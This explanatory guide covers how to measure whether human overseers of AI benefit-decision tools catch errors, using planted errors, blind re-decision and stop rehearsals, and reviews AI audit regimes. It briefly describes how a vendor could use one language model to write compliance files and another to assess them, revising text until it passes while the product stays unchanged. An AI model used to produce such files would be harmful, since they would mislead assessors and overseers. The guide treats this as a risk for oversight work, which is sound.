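An output is either right or wrong, and an overseer either accepts it or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the same four for airport staff, who clear or stop bags that may or may not contain a weapon. Three rates summarise them:

- override rate = all overrides ÷ all outputs
- detection rate = overrides of wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs
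- false override rate = overrides of right outputs ÷ all right outputs

Suppose the benefits departments of two invented cities, Alder and Birch, use different tools.

| In one month | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Overrides of wrong outputs | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong outputs | 800 | 250 |
| **Override rate** | 3% | 3% |
| **Detection rate** | 30% | 96% |
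| **False override rate** | 0.65% | 0.62% |
| Errors that remain | 620 | 70 |

The errors that remain are the wrong outputs that overseers miss plus the correct outputs that they wrongly override. That makes 620 errors in Alder (560 + 60) and 70 in Birch (10 + 60), assuming that overriding a wrong output always leads to the right decision. Alder's applicants face almost nine times as many errors as Birch's, although both departments can truthfully report that staff override 3% of outputs.

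If *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

A reviewer who knows only the left side of the equation can't work out the three unknowns on the right. If the rate falls from 3% to 1% over a year, the vendor may have improved the tool, or the staff may have stopped checking its output.

Checking the overrides doesn't help much either, since 80% of them are justified in both cities. The cities differ in the 9,700 outputs that staff accepted, of which about one in 17 is wrong in Alder but only one in 970 in Birch. A reviewer with 20 hours of an expert's time could have 100 accepted outputs rechecked, at 12 minutes each. She should expect about six errors in Alder and most likely none in Birch.

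Regulators ask for override figures. The Dutch data protection authority's guidance of July 2025 calls for continuous monitoring through metrics, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. In the UK, the ICO's *Human review* expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The reasons are more useful than the count. For example, if forty of Alder's overrides mention a missing letter, the reviewer has found a fault in the form software.

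She needs the false override rate because a department can raise detection by telling staff to override more freely. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. If they step in on weaker evidence, they catch more errors but also wrongly override more correct outputs. If Alder's manager demanded more overrides, and detection rose from 30% to 50% while false overrides rose from 0.65% to 5%, applicants would face 860 errors, more than the 800 the tool makes alone.

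### Deciding a sample again without seeing the output

The logs don't record how many outputs were wrong, so the reviewer has to estimate the number. She draws a random sample from all the tool's outputs in the period, including those that staff overrode and those in files that nobody opened. Experienced caseworkers from outside the team then decide each case afresh. They must not see the score, the rank, the earlier decision or any note that reveals them, so that the tool's answer can't influence theirs. They should have only the documents that the department held at the time, because the tool could not have used a payslip that arrived a month later. After the caseworkers have recorded their answers, the reviewer compares them with the tool's.

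She also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. If the tool scores an applicant 58 and the experts would have given 62, the difference counts as an error only if it changes whether or when the family gets its money.

Suppose the experts decide 400 of Alder's cases and find the tool wrong in 32, or 8%. The 95% interval runs from about 5.7% to 11%, which means between 570 and 1,110 wrong outputs in the month. Alder's overseers made 240 justified overrides, so their detection rate is between 22% and 42%. In Birch the experts find 10 errors in 400, which gives an interval of 1.4% to 4.5% and a detection rate between 53% and 100%. The reviewer couldn't defend the 96% figure on this evidence, but she could show that Birch's oversight works better than Alder's.

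These ranges treat the 240 justified overrides as known. To establish that number, the same experts also have to decide the 300 overridden cases, mixed in with the others so that they can't tell which cases were overridden. At 12 minutes a case, 700 cases take 140 hours, or 280 if two people decide each one. A department might do this once a year and recheck 100 accepted outputs every month.

Two experts should decide at least some of the cases separately, because they will sometimes disagree. Suppose they disagree on 16 of Alder's 400 cases, in addition to the 32 where both think the tool was wrong. The reviewer can ask a third expert to decide, or have the two discuss each case using the rules. If they still can't agree, she should report a range. If all 16 cases stay unresolved, the tool's error rate in the sample is between 8%, if it was right in all of them, and 12%, if it was wrong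 in all of them. The overseers' detection rate would then be between 30% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error.

Experts agree more on some questions than on others, so the reviewer should measure their agreement rather than assume it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had airport security officers rate the same X-ray images and calculated how consistent their ratings were, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.84 on whether an image showed an unrealistic scene and 0.04 on whether an object looked distorted, which few officers reported. If two senior caseworkers often disagree about whether a household's income is "stable", the department can't fairly say that an overseer got that question wrong. It needs to clarify the rule before testing overseers on it.

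In blind re-decision, experts who trained in the same office may share its habits, and so may agree with each other and with the tool on decisions that a court would reject. A larger sample won't fix this, but adding one or two people from another city or an advice centre would help.

### Is there time to check?

The reviewer can compare caseload with staff hours in Alder, as she did in the housing department. Five overseers with a combined 600 hours a month for 10,000 outputs can spend an average of 3.6 minutes on each.

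She then times a few experienced caseworkers while they check twenty ordinary files properly. If they average 12 minutes per file, the team can check 3,000 outputs a month. Checking every output would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 17 overseers.

The result could also explain the detection rate. If the overseers properly check 3,000 cases chosen at random, they will come across only about 30% of the errors, the share that Alder's staff catch. Perhaps they recognise every error in the files they read and approve the other 7,000 unread. If so, more training would achieve nothing, and the department should hire people, send fewer cases to the tool, or help the overseers choose which cases to read. But they may instead skim every file and notice only the obvious mistakes. The time staff spent on each file can help the reviewer tell which is happening, although long times are weak evidence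 of careful reading.

If Birch also has 600 hours, its detection rate of 96% looks too good for the time available. Staff could reach that rate if the tool's errors are easy to see, such as the wrong applicant's name on a payslip, or if the tool flags low-confidence cases and staff concentrate on those. Otherwise the reviewer should suspect the data. For example, the experts who decided the sample may have known what the overseers had done.

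A department may reasonably decide to check only 3,000 cases. It should then choose them openly, by risk or at random, and describe the rest as unchecked. The reviewer should also check the 12-minute figure, since a manager who wants to avoid hiring has a reason to base it on the fastest caseworker. One way is to compare the errors people find in 12 minutes with those people find without a time limit.

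### Planting errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that the reviewer plants to see whether the overseers notice it. She knows where each one is and what the right answer was, so she doesn't have to search 10,000 outputs for natural errors.

1. Take closed cases that the experts have already decided, and change the names and identifying details.
2. Give each case a wrong output of a kind the tool really produces, such as a refusal that overlooks a letter about a lost job.
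3. Put the cases into the ordinary queue, a few each day, spread over all the overseers and several weeks.
4. Give the list to one person outside the team and block every letter, payment and database entry that these cases could trigger.
5. Record who caught each error, how long they took and what they did next.
6. Show the overseers the errors afterwards, including those they caught.

Suppose the overseers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. It comes from Wilson's formula, which works well with small samples:

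(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share caught, *n* the number planted, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 120 caught out of 200 the share is the same, but the interval shrinks to between 53% and 67%. Four times as many planted errors make the interval about half as wide.

The result is precise enough to reject a claim that overseers catch nine errors in ten, but too rough to compare individual overseers. If five people each receive ten planted errors, one might catch four and another eight. The intervals for their catch rates would be 17% to 69% and 49% to 94%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

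The interval also covers only chance, not the possibility that planted errors are easier or harder to notice than natural ones, which is often the larger uncertainty. Suppose the reviewer plants 25 refusals with the wrong person's wage record and 25 with a dropped letter, and staff catch 24 of the first kind and 6 of the second. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but if nearly all the natural errors in this office involve dropped letters, the relevant rate is 24%. She should plant errors in the proportions that the blind re-decision found, or report each type separately.

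#### Protecting applicants

Planted cases should never delay or change a real person's benefit, so the reviewer uses copies of closed cases and tests the block on letters and payments before she starts. Each file needs a telephone number that the test team answers, because an overseer may rightly phone the applicant. Fifty cases at 12 minutes each take ten hours of checking, which someone should cover if the office is already behind.

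Staff who know that the queue contains planted test cases may assume a strange application is one of them, and a family with an unusual claim would then get less attention than it needs. The department should tell overseers to treat every case as real and should keep planted cases rare, such as 50 in 10,000.

#### Consent, and the behaviour of people under test

Discussing the plan with staff and their representatives is more honest than asking each overseer to sign a consent form, which has limited value because few people feel free to refuse their employer. That discussion includes announcing that planted cases will appear during the next three months, and explaining who will see the results and what managers may not do with them. The announcement needn't reveal which cases are planted or when each will arrive.

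Some overseers will be more careful after the announcement, so the detection rate the reviewer measures is probably higher than usual. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI answers in science, starts from a verified reference answer, introduces one known error, and compares neutral conditions with ones in which the checker is explicitly auditing. In a benefits office, the reviewer could measure this difference by planting 25 errors in ordinary weeks and 25 in a week when she has told everyone that an audit is under way. If staff catch 8 in the ordinary weeks and 18 in the audit week, they can recognise many of the errors but don't usually look for them. If they catch 8 in both, effort isn't the problem, and she should find out whether they have the information and training to see the errors.

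The protocol's worked example is in organic chemistry. According to the paper, using the protocol for patient care would require validation with clinical cases and clinicians. The same caution applies to benefits.

### Where organisations have planted errors before

Published results from working AI deployments are scarce. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether the person disagrees with the AI. The ICO suggests considering this but doesn't expect it, and gives no results. Most of the numbers come from experiments such as the one in which doctors received flawed advice from GPT-4o. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and finds a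 disconnect between research and practice. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. It finds that technical researchers measure the models' errors and bias, while those who write about governance measure neither oversight nor redress.

Airports have much more experience. Many of them use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Because real threats are very rare, this gives security officers more threats to find and feedback on their performance. At many airports, EU rules require officers who detect less than a minimum share of the images to take further training and pass a test before they return to screening. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that officers at one European airport detected 88%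 of the planted images, and they cite earlier studies that found about 80% and 90%.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the planted images, and the officers judged about a third unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. An officer could learn to spot the bad editing instead of the threat, and the hit rate would then overstate how well the airport finds real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, because the officers found two-thirds of the images realistic.

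A reviewer can check whether caseworkers could recognize her planted errors as fakes. She mixes twenty of them with twenty natural errors and asks caseworkers who won't take part in the oversight test to pick out the fakes. If they do much better than chance, something is giving the fakes away, such as a date format or a surname that nobody in the city has.

The United States has also sent undercover testers through checkpoints. Good Morning America cites an ABC News report that screeners failed to stop inspectors carrying weapons or explosive materials 95% of the time, and describes the results of a later round as poor but better. These results can't be compared directly with the European hit rates, because an undercover test covers the whole checkpoint, including the search of the person. Still, they are a reason not to treat a good score on planted images as proof that the checkpoint works.

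Who runs a test can matter as much as its design. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor, and the TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Officials had long suspected that the tests weren't staying secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after the TSA discussed the contractor's results with local managers. A housing department should therefore have someone from outside plant the errors, and keep the list of errors from the overseers' manager.

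The TSA also made less use of its results than it could have. Up to 14% of airports submitted no data on planted images in one of the years GAO examined, and nobody had analysed the submitted data for national trends. Local managers did use the scores to decide which officers needed more training. It is harder to establish whether the programme makes screeners better at catching real threats, because real threats are so rare and the TSA keeps the test results secret.

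Tests also become less useful once staff learn to detect them. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US agency, explains that when officers consistently detect the testers' methods, the testers switch to harder ones. It describes the purpose as finding weaknesses in training, procedures and technology rather than catching an officer who missed something. In a benefits office, the reviewer should use new planted cases each time but keep a few types of case the same, so that she can tell whether a change in results comes from the staff or the test.

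### Does the override stand?

The detection rate counts an override as a success when the overseer enters it, even if someone else later changes it back. The reviewer should therefore take a random sample of overridden cases and check each applicant's letter and payment several weeks later. Suppose she checks 60 of Alder's 300 overrides and finds that the payments office used the tool's original result in 12 of them, because its software used the score instead of the caseworker's decision. If one fifth of the 240 justified overrides fail in the same way, only 192 reach applicants, and the share of wrong outputs actually corrected falls from 30% to 24%.

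The reviewer should ask who reversed each override and on what grounds. A supervisor is doing her job if she corrects mistaken overrides, but not if she restores the original score every time and gives the same sentence as the reason.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, also wants operators to be able to act without fear of repercussions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). To test this, the reviewer can compare the appraisals, bonuses, shifts and contract renewals of staff who often override the system with those of staff who rarely do. With only five overseers, she can't draw a statistical conclusion, but she can read their appraisals for comments such as "needs to trust the system more".

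The comparison can mislead in a larger office as well. People who override often may be slow or wrong, so a manager could have a fair reason to rate them lower. The reviewer can use the blind re-decisions to look only at those whose overrides the experts mostly agreed with. If these people still receive worse appraisals than colleagues who accept everything, the department is punishing good oversight. She should also interview staff who have left, since they have less to lose by answering frankly.

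### Rehearsing a stop

An organisation that says it can switch its system off should do so once while nothing is wrong. The reviewer picks a date with the director, chooses a quiet period, and arranges for urgent cases to go straight to a caseworker. An overseer then reports an invented fault, for instance that every applicant with a hyphenated surname is getting a score of zero. She starts a clock and notes:

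- when someone with the authority to stop the tool hears about the fault;
- when the last output leaves the system;
- what happens to letters and payments already in the queue;
- when staff begin to decide cases by hand;
- who may restart the tool, and what they check first.

It is easy to forget decisions that are still waiting to be sent when the tool stops. If the tool stops at 10:15 but the print room sends the morning's refusals at noon, the stop has not protected the families who receive them.

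The rehearsal also shows whether the department could keep up with its cases if the tool stayed off. Alder's staff can handle 3,000 cases a month at 12 minutes each, and even that optimistically assumes that deciding a case from scratch takes no longer than checking one. With the tool off, the backlog would grow by 7,000 cases a month. A director who knows this will be very reluctant to stop the tool for a fault that affects only some applicants. The ICO suggests agreeing on a fallback, such as a partly or fully manual process, and on how long it can be used while developers fix the problem. Alder's plan would have to include borrowed staff or a simpler rule that pays people provisionally and checks them later.

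The first rehearsal can take place around a table, with the log open and nobody touching the system. This is safer than a live test and will reveal missing phone numbers and confused responsibilities, but it won't reveal problems with the controls themselves, such as a stop button that needs a password only the vendor has.

### How good is good enough?

No law sets a pass mark for a detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight under the AI Act is "effective". In May 2026 the EDPS published a checklist on human intervention. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it calls for logs, performance indicators, analysis of the causes of failures, and the authority to override or suspend a system. These items make good headings for a test plan, but an organisation still has to set its own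 pass marks.

The reviewer should make the department set its targets before it sees any results, because a department that has already scored 60% will think 60% is a reasonable target. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which suggests limiting the errors that remain after oversight, weighted by the harm they do. Alder might accept 200 cases a month in the wrong place in the queue if each error delays a family by two days, but no more than 20 wrongful refusals. It could meet that target through better oversight, a better tool or a rule that the tool never recommends refusal.

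The target should also include delay. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of the research work their systems produce, recording each defect's severity, whether a person reviewed the work, and how long it took anyone to find the defect. A benefits department that corrects wrongful refusals within a week does much less harm than one that makes the same number but corrects them after six months of arrears.

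A reviewer can run fewer tests on a low-risk tool. Under the EDPS's checklist, EDPS (2026), oversight should be more formal and robust where the risk to people is high, and lighter methods are acceptable where it is low. For software that sorts incoming post, the capacity check and a review of 100 accepted outputs would be enough. A tool that can lead to a refusal of housing benefit justifies planted errors and a live rehearsal.

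Before anyone plants the first error, the department should also name the person who will act on the findings and set a deadline for her to do so. In a public version of a classified 2019 report, GAO found that the TSA had sometimes taken up to seven months just to assign an office to begin fixing a weakness that covert tests had exposed. Over seven months, Alder's 620 remaining errors a month would add up to 4,340.

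## What do auditors ask for, and what have audits found?

Besides a tool's detection rate, an auditor has to establish what the tool is for, who actually uses it, and whether anyone acts on its faults. The vendor and the department will usually give her a document on each point. To check whether these documents are accurate, she needs a record that wasn't created for the audit and a test she runs herself.

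### A request list for the housing benefit tool

The table lists four claims about the tool that ranks housing benefit applications and what a reviewer could request or do to check each one. All the details are invented.

| | Purpose | Actual use | Power to override | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tool only sets the order in which caseworkers read applications | Only the housing benefit team uses the ranking, and staff read every file | A caseworker can change any result before it reaches the applicant | The department measures errors every month and corrects their causes |
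| Document | The vendor's instructions, sales slides and contract | The written procedure and the entry in the city's inventory | The job description and the policy on user permissions | The monitoring plan, with its error limit and the name of the person responsible |
| System record that should agree | The settings in force, and every field the tool writes to | Sign-ins, file openings and data exports | The times at which caseworkers changed results, letters went out and payments started | The monthly results and the changes that followed them |
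| Independent test | Submit made-up applications to a test copy and follow each one to its end | Trace twenty refusals that the reviewer picked herself | Plant errors in copies of closed cases, and check what applicants received after real overrides | Have outside caseworkers decide 100 accepted cases again without seeing the result |
| Finding that would defeat the claim | An application that scores under 40 gets a refusal that nobody decided | The fraud team downloads the ranking every Friday | The payments office uses the tool's original result | Errors passed the limit in March and nobody acted until the auditor called |

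Before the reviewer picks any cases, she has to check that the department's lists are complete by comparing them with a source outside the tool. If the post room and the website received 3,000 applications in May and the tool's log contains 2,870, she should find out what happened to the other 130.

A single refusal in a file that nobody opened disproves the claim that staff read every file, but not the claim that they read 98% of them. If the department claims 98% and the reviewer finds five unread files in a random sample of 60, she can still reject the claim, because the chance of finding that many would be less than 1% if it were true.

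### Where the list comes from

The table follows the "criterion audit" method from *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024). An independent auditor checks a system against published conditions drawn from a law or standard, then publishes whether it meets each one. Every condition must be precise enough for the auditor to reach a clear opinion from evidence she can get. Lam and colleagues adapted the method from financial auditing and have used it to audit hiring tools.

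The auditor first finds out what the system does and how people use it. The organisation then submits documents, and she forms a provisional opinion on each condition. Next she checks whether the documents are accurate, for instance by reading official correspondence or watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally she publishes the result and certifies whether the system passed.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 conditions for hiring tools, and three of them build on each other. The organisation must have someone accountable for the risk of discrimination, define that person's duties, and show that the person has carried them out. Under a more detailed condition, the person must also have influence over changes to the product. An organisation could quickly write documents that satisfy the first two, but it can satisfy the third only with records of past work. The monitoring column in the table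 applies the same idea.

Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the organisation tests itself and the auditor checks its evidence. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is cheaper for an organisation that has many systems and its own audit team. The table uses both, and a reviewer short of time should drop the tests on low-risk tools first.

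Splitting an audit among specialists also creates a risk that one of them won't pass on a fact another needs. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that shows candidates in pages, so recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague who calculates how often the tool selects men and women, because "appears on the first page" may be a better measure of selection than "received a score". The same would apply in the housing department if the screen showed only the top forty files.

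Three published frameworks cover parts of this subject. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, with four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation records the system's purpose, setting, users and affected people, and defines how people will oversee it. These are the first three columns of the table. NIST sets no pass marks, so an organisation can complete the Map function for a bad tool.

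ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to manage AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, such as the competence of their auditors. If the housing vendor shows a 42001 certificate, the compliance officer should check which offices and activities it covers. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the vendor has working procedures, but the certifier did not check whether the ranking is right or whether caseworkers in her city can change it.

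The official European standards would fit the AI Act more closely, but most are still in draft. To help fill the gap, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's duties into eleven requirements and lists ways to check each. It labels every check as either a control, which concerns procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures how something behaves.

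Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for technical robustness, five of which are tests, such as deliberately breaking a component. Their seven checks for human oversight are all controls. An assessor confirms that an operator can take over, that staff are able to supervise, and that tamper-evident logs exist, but doesn't measure whether the staff notice a wrong output. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. A reviewer who relied on it alone could approve Dana's department as soon as it gave her a working override button, even if she never had time to press it.

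### Who checks a system before it goes on sale in the EU

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before the provider sells it or puts it into service. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system.

| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as benefits, hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider |
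| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own legislation, often a notified body |

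A provider that checks itself follows Annex VI. It verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation (Annex IV lists the contents), and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can demand access to the training and test data, and can ask for more tests or run them itself.

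Most of the official standards don't exist yet, so providers of biometric systems will mostly have to use an outside body. A vendor whose tool ranks families for housing benefit checks its own system. EU lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that outside checks should be limited at first because professional certifiers had too little experience with these risks. This practical reason doesn't make the housing vendor's declaration any more independent. The compliance officer should ask which standards the declaration cites and request the test reports behind it.

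### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

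The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

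The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' role in the decision. An employer can use that description to avoid the audit, much as a vendor can try to avoid scrutiny by calling its tool "decision support".

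Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested which audit reports and notices a job seeker could find. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The research team checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

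Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other 95% broke the law. An employer might have posted no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, is still looking for an auditor, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. They call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it covers professional jobs better than warehouse or shop work.

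The published audits looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it, and one employer withdrew a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, so its lawyers may consider it less risky not to publish.

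Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed a later and larger collection, made up of every audit they could find up to November 2024 (116 audits in 44 reports). In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier figure, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

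Gerchick and colleagues were more worried about the data used in the audits than about the ratios. Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios don't measure anything about the tool. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data.

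In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* other applicants gave no information, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

Suppose that, in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied these extreme assumptions to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An auditor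 who declares that such a tool "passed" claims more than the data support, although neither figure shows that the tools discriminated. One auditor did so even when information was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

The New York State Comptroller audited how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits under the law.) The Comptroller published the results in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

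RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city staff found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the city had missed. One company could account for several instances, so this doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law. But the gap is far too large to blame on borderline cases. For other reviewers, this suggests that a low count of violations may reflect how hard someone looked.

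The law relies on complaints, but few applicants were in a position to make one. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, and job applicants often didn't know a tool had screened them. Those who did know could be misdirected when they called the city's 311 helpline. N'dure, in an online guide for employers, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. An employer that hid its tool was therefore less likely to face a complaint than one that posted an incomplete notice.

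### What public audit offices have found in government

Public audit offices can avoid some of these problems because the bodies they examine neither choose nor pay them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that public bodies were using. It applied the same basic requirements to each, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as access rights. Three met all the requirements. The other six had faults that ranged from weak control over the algorithm's performance to risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

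The Court chose which nine algorithms to audit, so we can't infer from its results that two thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. The results do show that an auditor can apply one set of criteria to very different systems and get both passes and failures, which gives a pass some value. By contrast, Gerchick and colleagues could not find any published failing result from the New York auditor that awarded passes.

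In 2024 the Court followed up with a broader survey instead of a retest. The 70 government organisations it asked reported 433 AI systems, only about 5% of which were in the government's public register of algorithms.

American auditors have found similar gaps. In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how state agencies govern their AI. According to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* (Werner, 2025), agencies were largely on their own, without strong central oversight or clear internal policies. A second report, in 2026, covered New York City. City & State (2026) describes the city as relying on its agencies to self-report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman responded that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

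Both descriptions can be true, because agencies can report a record number of tools and still leave some out. A central office could estimate how many are missing by comparing the reports of five randomly chosen agencies with their invoices. If the five reported 40 tools and their invoices showed another 20, the city's list would probably be far from complete, though five agencies are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

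### Convincing documents about systems that don't exist

All these audits began with documents, and documents have become much easier to produce. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, because almost no real documentation is public. They wanted the excerpts to test whether AI models can judge compliance with the AI Act.

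They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, in three stages:

1. The model described a system for one of eight uses, such as hiring, exam supervision or credit scoring.
2. It received one article of the Act, for example the one on human oversight, and planned how the system would comply with it or breach it.
3. It wrote an excerpt of the kind a provider might submit to show that it complied.

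Marino and colleagues steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three legal experts from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers rated how plausible it was that a large company in Europe would give each excerpt to its assessor. The median rating was 4 out of 5.

The experts also rated from 1 to 5 how likely the described system was to comply. Of their 360 ratings, 154 (43%) were a 4 or a 5. These high ratings were not mistakes, because the experts were judging the systems as described, and many of the descriptions were of compliant systems. But none of these systems had been built or tested. A reviewer who reads only the documentation can likewise judge only whether the system would comply if everything in the file were true.

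The study is good evidence that fluent, detailed writing no longer indicates that somebody did the work it describes. It does not show that a forged file would survive a real audit. The experts did not have to tell real documents from invented ones, and they had no vendor to question. Marino and colleagues point out that real assessments often involve a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. A file written for a real product could also contradict the product's website or contract.

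Experts also disagree about honest files. Their agreement on compliance was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For one excerpt about credit scoring, two experts gave the highest rating and the third gave the lowest. Part of the disagreement arose because one expert was consistently strict and another lenient. If an organisation sends its file to a single assessor, the verdict may therefore depend on who that assessor is.

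AI models can both write and read these files. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Some models scored excerpts too high, and OpenAI's o3-mini rated 54% of them above the experts' median. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that compares a developer's description of a system with five laws and policies in under two minutes, for about $3.

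Such tools help find gaps, like a missing section on how accurate a system is for older applicants, but they can't detect a false statement that fits the rest of the file. Yang and colleagues note that most regulatory audits use documentation as their main evidence, and Marino and colleagues warn that developers could adjust their files to get a good result. A vendor could have one model write the file and another assess it, then revise the text until it passed, without changing the product.

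The compliance officer can protect herself by choosing five factual sentences from the file and asking for the evidence behind each. Suppose the vendor's file mentions a test on 2,000 past applications from three cities. She asks for the dated results, the name of the person who ran the test, and a half-hour call to watch that person rerun it. Then she asks for the same figures for applicants over 60 only. Someone who ran the test can probably produce them within minutes, but faking them would require inventing 2,000 consistent applications first.

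### Who gets access, and who chooses the auditor

How much evidence auditors can get depends partly on whether they work under contract. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that contracted auditors can usually see inside the organisation, but the organisation often selects and pays them. Outside auditors, such as academics, journalists and campaigners, choose their own targets but struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate when they publish. The paper reviews 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, law, government and consulting, and finds that only some audits led to consequences such as a product redesign or a change of policy.

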